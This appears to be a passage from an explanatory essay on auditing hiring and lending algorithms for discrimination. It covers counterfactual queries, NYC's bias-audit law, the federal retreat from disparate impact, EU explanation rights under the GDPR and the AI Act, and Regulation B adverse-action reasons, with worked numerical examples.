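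Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They say this kind of fairness concerns what would happen under an intervention, which observational data can't settle without causal assumptions. This is a good objection to an auditor who has only a file of past decisions, but it is less convincing against one who can query the model, because changing the recorded group is an intervention. That auditor still can't certify a complex model from a finite number of queries, but she can measure how it responds to the recorded group among the applicants she tests.

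A more common difficulty is that the model may not receive the protected attribute. An employer can remove the sex field and truthfully report that sex is not an input, which leaves the auditor with nothing to swap. She can swap names or memberships of women's clubs instead, but those carry other information too. Adler and colleagues developed their measure of indirect influence for such cases. In the hiring example, it would alter the records of 75 men and 75 women to make career gaps equally common in both groups, which would change 150 of the 2,000 decisions. This would correctly flag the career gap as a possible proxy for sex, but it wouldn't show that the employer used it as one.

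### Is discrimination by an algorithm easier to detect?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can repeatedly test a model on the same application, changing only the name from a woman's to a man's. A recruiter who rejects a woman can't forget her application and judge it afresh with a man's name on it, and he may hide his reason or not know it.

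The search for hidden biases by Arcuschin and colleagues supports conclusions about a single model because it can give that model thousands of near-identical loan applications. A loan officer could not judge so many without noticing the test. In economists' experiments with matched résumés, each employer sees only a few, so the results are better evidence about a labour market than about any one recruiter.

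The argument depends on the auditor having access. COMPAS is also an algorithm, but its critics could not query it, and the role of race stayed in dispute. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the benefits won't come automatically, and write that the law must require firms to keep the records that outsiders need.

Those records matter because much of the possible discrimination lies in choices people make before the model exists, when they decide what outcome it should predict, what inputs it receives and which past cases it learns from. In the hiring example, an auditor can find the career-gap rule within minutes by querying the model. But the auditor needs documents and testimony to find out whether the employer adopted the rule because of evidence about job performance or because a manager wanted fewer mothers on the staff.

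Queries also test only the part of the process that the model performs. Suppose a recruiter interviews the 500 men and 350 women whom the model selects, then hires half of the men and two-fifths of the women, or 250 men and 140 women. The ratio for the whole process is 0.56, but an auditor who tested only the model would still report 0.70. The recruiter's decisions remain as hard to examine as they were before the model was introduced.

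Kleinberg and his co-authors are therefore right about disparate treatment by the model itself, if the auditor can query the deployed version with realistic inputs. Their argument is weaker for motives and for human decisions based on the model's output. If the employer has kept records of who applied and who succeeded, a disparity in an algorithm's decisions is no easier to measure than one in a recruiter's.

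### New York City requires a disparity

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use this software only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

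The audit measures a disparity. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* summarises the city's rule, which requires selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the career-gap model, the auditor would report impact ratios of 1.00 for men and 0.70 for women.

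Queries alone can't supply these numbers. The auditor also needs a file of applicants that includes their sex and race. If the file already contains the model's decisions, she doesn't need to query the model. Without the file, she could learn exactly how the model treats a career gap and still not know how many female applicants have one.

The law sets no passing score, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.70 and keep the model. The published figure might still cause trouble under other laws. Ogletree Deakins thinks an amendment to New York State's Human Rights Law increases the risk for employers whose tools have a disparate impact.

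In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that the city's reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the annual audit, the public summary and the notice to candidates as requirements and described gaps in enforcement.

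### The federal retreat from disparate impact

At the federal level, a ratio of 0.70 carries less weight than it did a year ago. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded on June 9 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had interpreted disparate impact unconstitutionally. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to an article on Mondaq, those guidelines require an employer whose selection method has an adverse impact to show through a formal study that the method is relevant to the job.

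The government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final action was projected for November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

The disparate impact provision in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, is still in force. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and its opinions don't bind the courts. A rejected applicant can still sue on the basis of a disparity, but she is less likely to get help from a federal agency.

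If agencies look only for disparate treatment, the audit that swaps recorded sex becomes more important. The career-gap model passes that audit, but the model that reached a ratio of 1.00 by accepting extra women would fail it. An employer who accepted extra women to satisfy a bias audit in New York could therefore create evidence of disparate treatment. Ignoring parental leave for both men and women would reduce the disparity without making any decision depend on recorded sex.

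### European rights to an explanation

European law gives individuals a right to reasons. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the parties disagreed about what that meant. The EU's highest court ruled on the case in February 2025.

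Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score showing very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed the formula, the value of each factor in her case and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check the company's account.

The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and clear enough. The court added that an Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

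Queries can supply such a statement, because it reports the effect of an input intervention. For the career-gap model, the employer could tell a rejected woman that the model would have selected her without the gap. The words "actually applied" also appear to rule out the conditional attribution as an answer, because the employer would then be telling her that her sex counted against her when the model did not use her sex.

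A single counterfactual may not meet the court's standard. The lender that accepts either income or savings could truthfully mention only income in its counterfactual, but to tell the applicant which data it used, it would also have to mention her savings.

The applicant also needs a way to know that the explanation is true. Casper and colleagues warn that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading. She can't check the explanation from her letter alone, but someone who can query the model can. The ruling may make such a test possible. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much to pass on. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the ruling also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

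Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or access to essential services, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A person who considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

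Queries can help identify the main elements of a hiring decision by showing that a career gap, for instance, led the model to reject an applicant. They can't show what role the model played in that decision. A recruiter might have read the application carefully and agreed with the model, or might have rejected everyone the model rejected without reading their applications. To find out, an auditor needs access to the employer's procedures and records.

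It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Its starting date was August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act and postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the article seems to be in force while the classification it depends on is not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the later date for systems used in employment and essential services.

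The amended Act also largely exempts systems on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer who installs the career-gap model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable. If software rejects an applicant without meaningful human involvement, she can rely on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling now. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

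### The reasons American lenders must give

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a scoring system, the regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored.

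The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. The main changes, which took effect on July 21, removed disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for special credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is uncertain whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

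A lender can use queries to find reasons, but it must still decide whom to compare the applicant with. The commentary accepts more than one method. A lender may pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

The refused applicant from the first section had an income of 40 and a debt of 12, both in thousands of dollars, and the lender's formula was 2 × income − 3 × debt. Suppose people who only just passed had an average income of 41 and average debt of 10.

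| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 50, debt 12) | 20 | 0 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed (income 41, debt 10) | 2 | 6 | Debt |

Both methods are acceptable and both calculations are correct, but they give different main reasons for the same refusal. For a scoring system that adds up points, each calculation gives the marginal Shapley values for its comparison group. A conditional attribution would be a poor basis for the notice because it could name a factor that the system never scored.

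Retraining can also change the main reason for a decision, though the notice only has to be accurate for the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues argue that this instability is a foreseeable risk that the AI Act would require providers of high-risk systems to disclose. The EU has postponed that provision to December 2027.

The applicant would learn more if the lender also told her which changes to her income or debt would have been enough to reverse the decision, because that information doesn't depend on which other applicants the lender chose for comparison.
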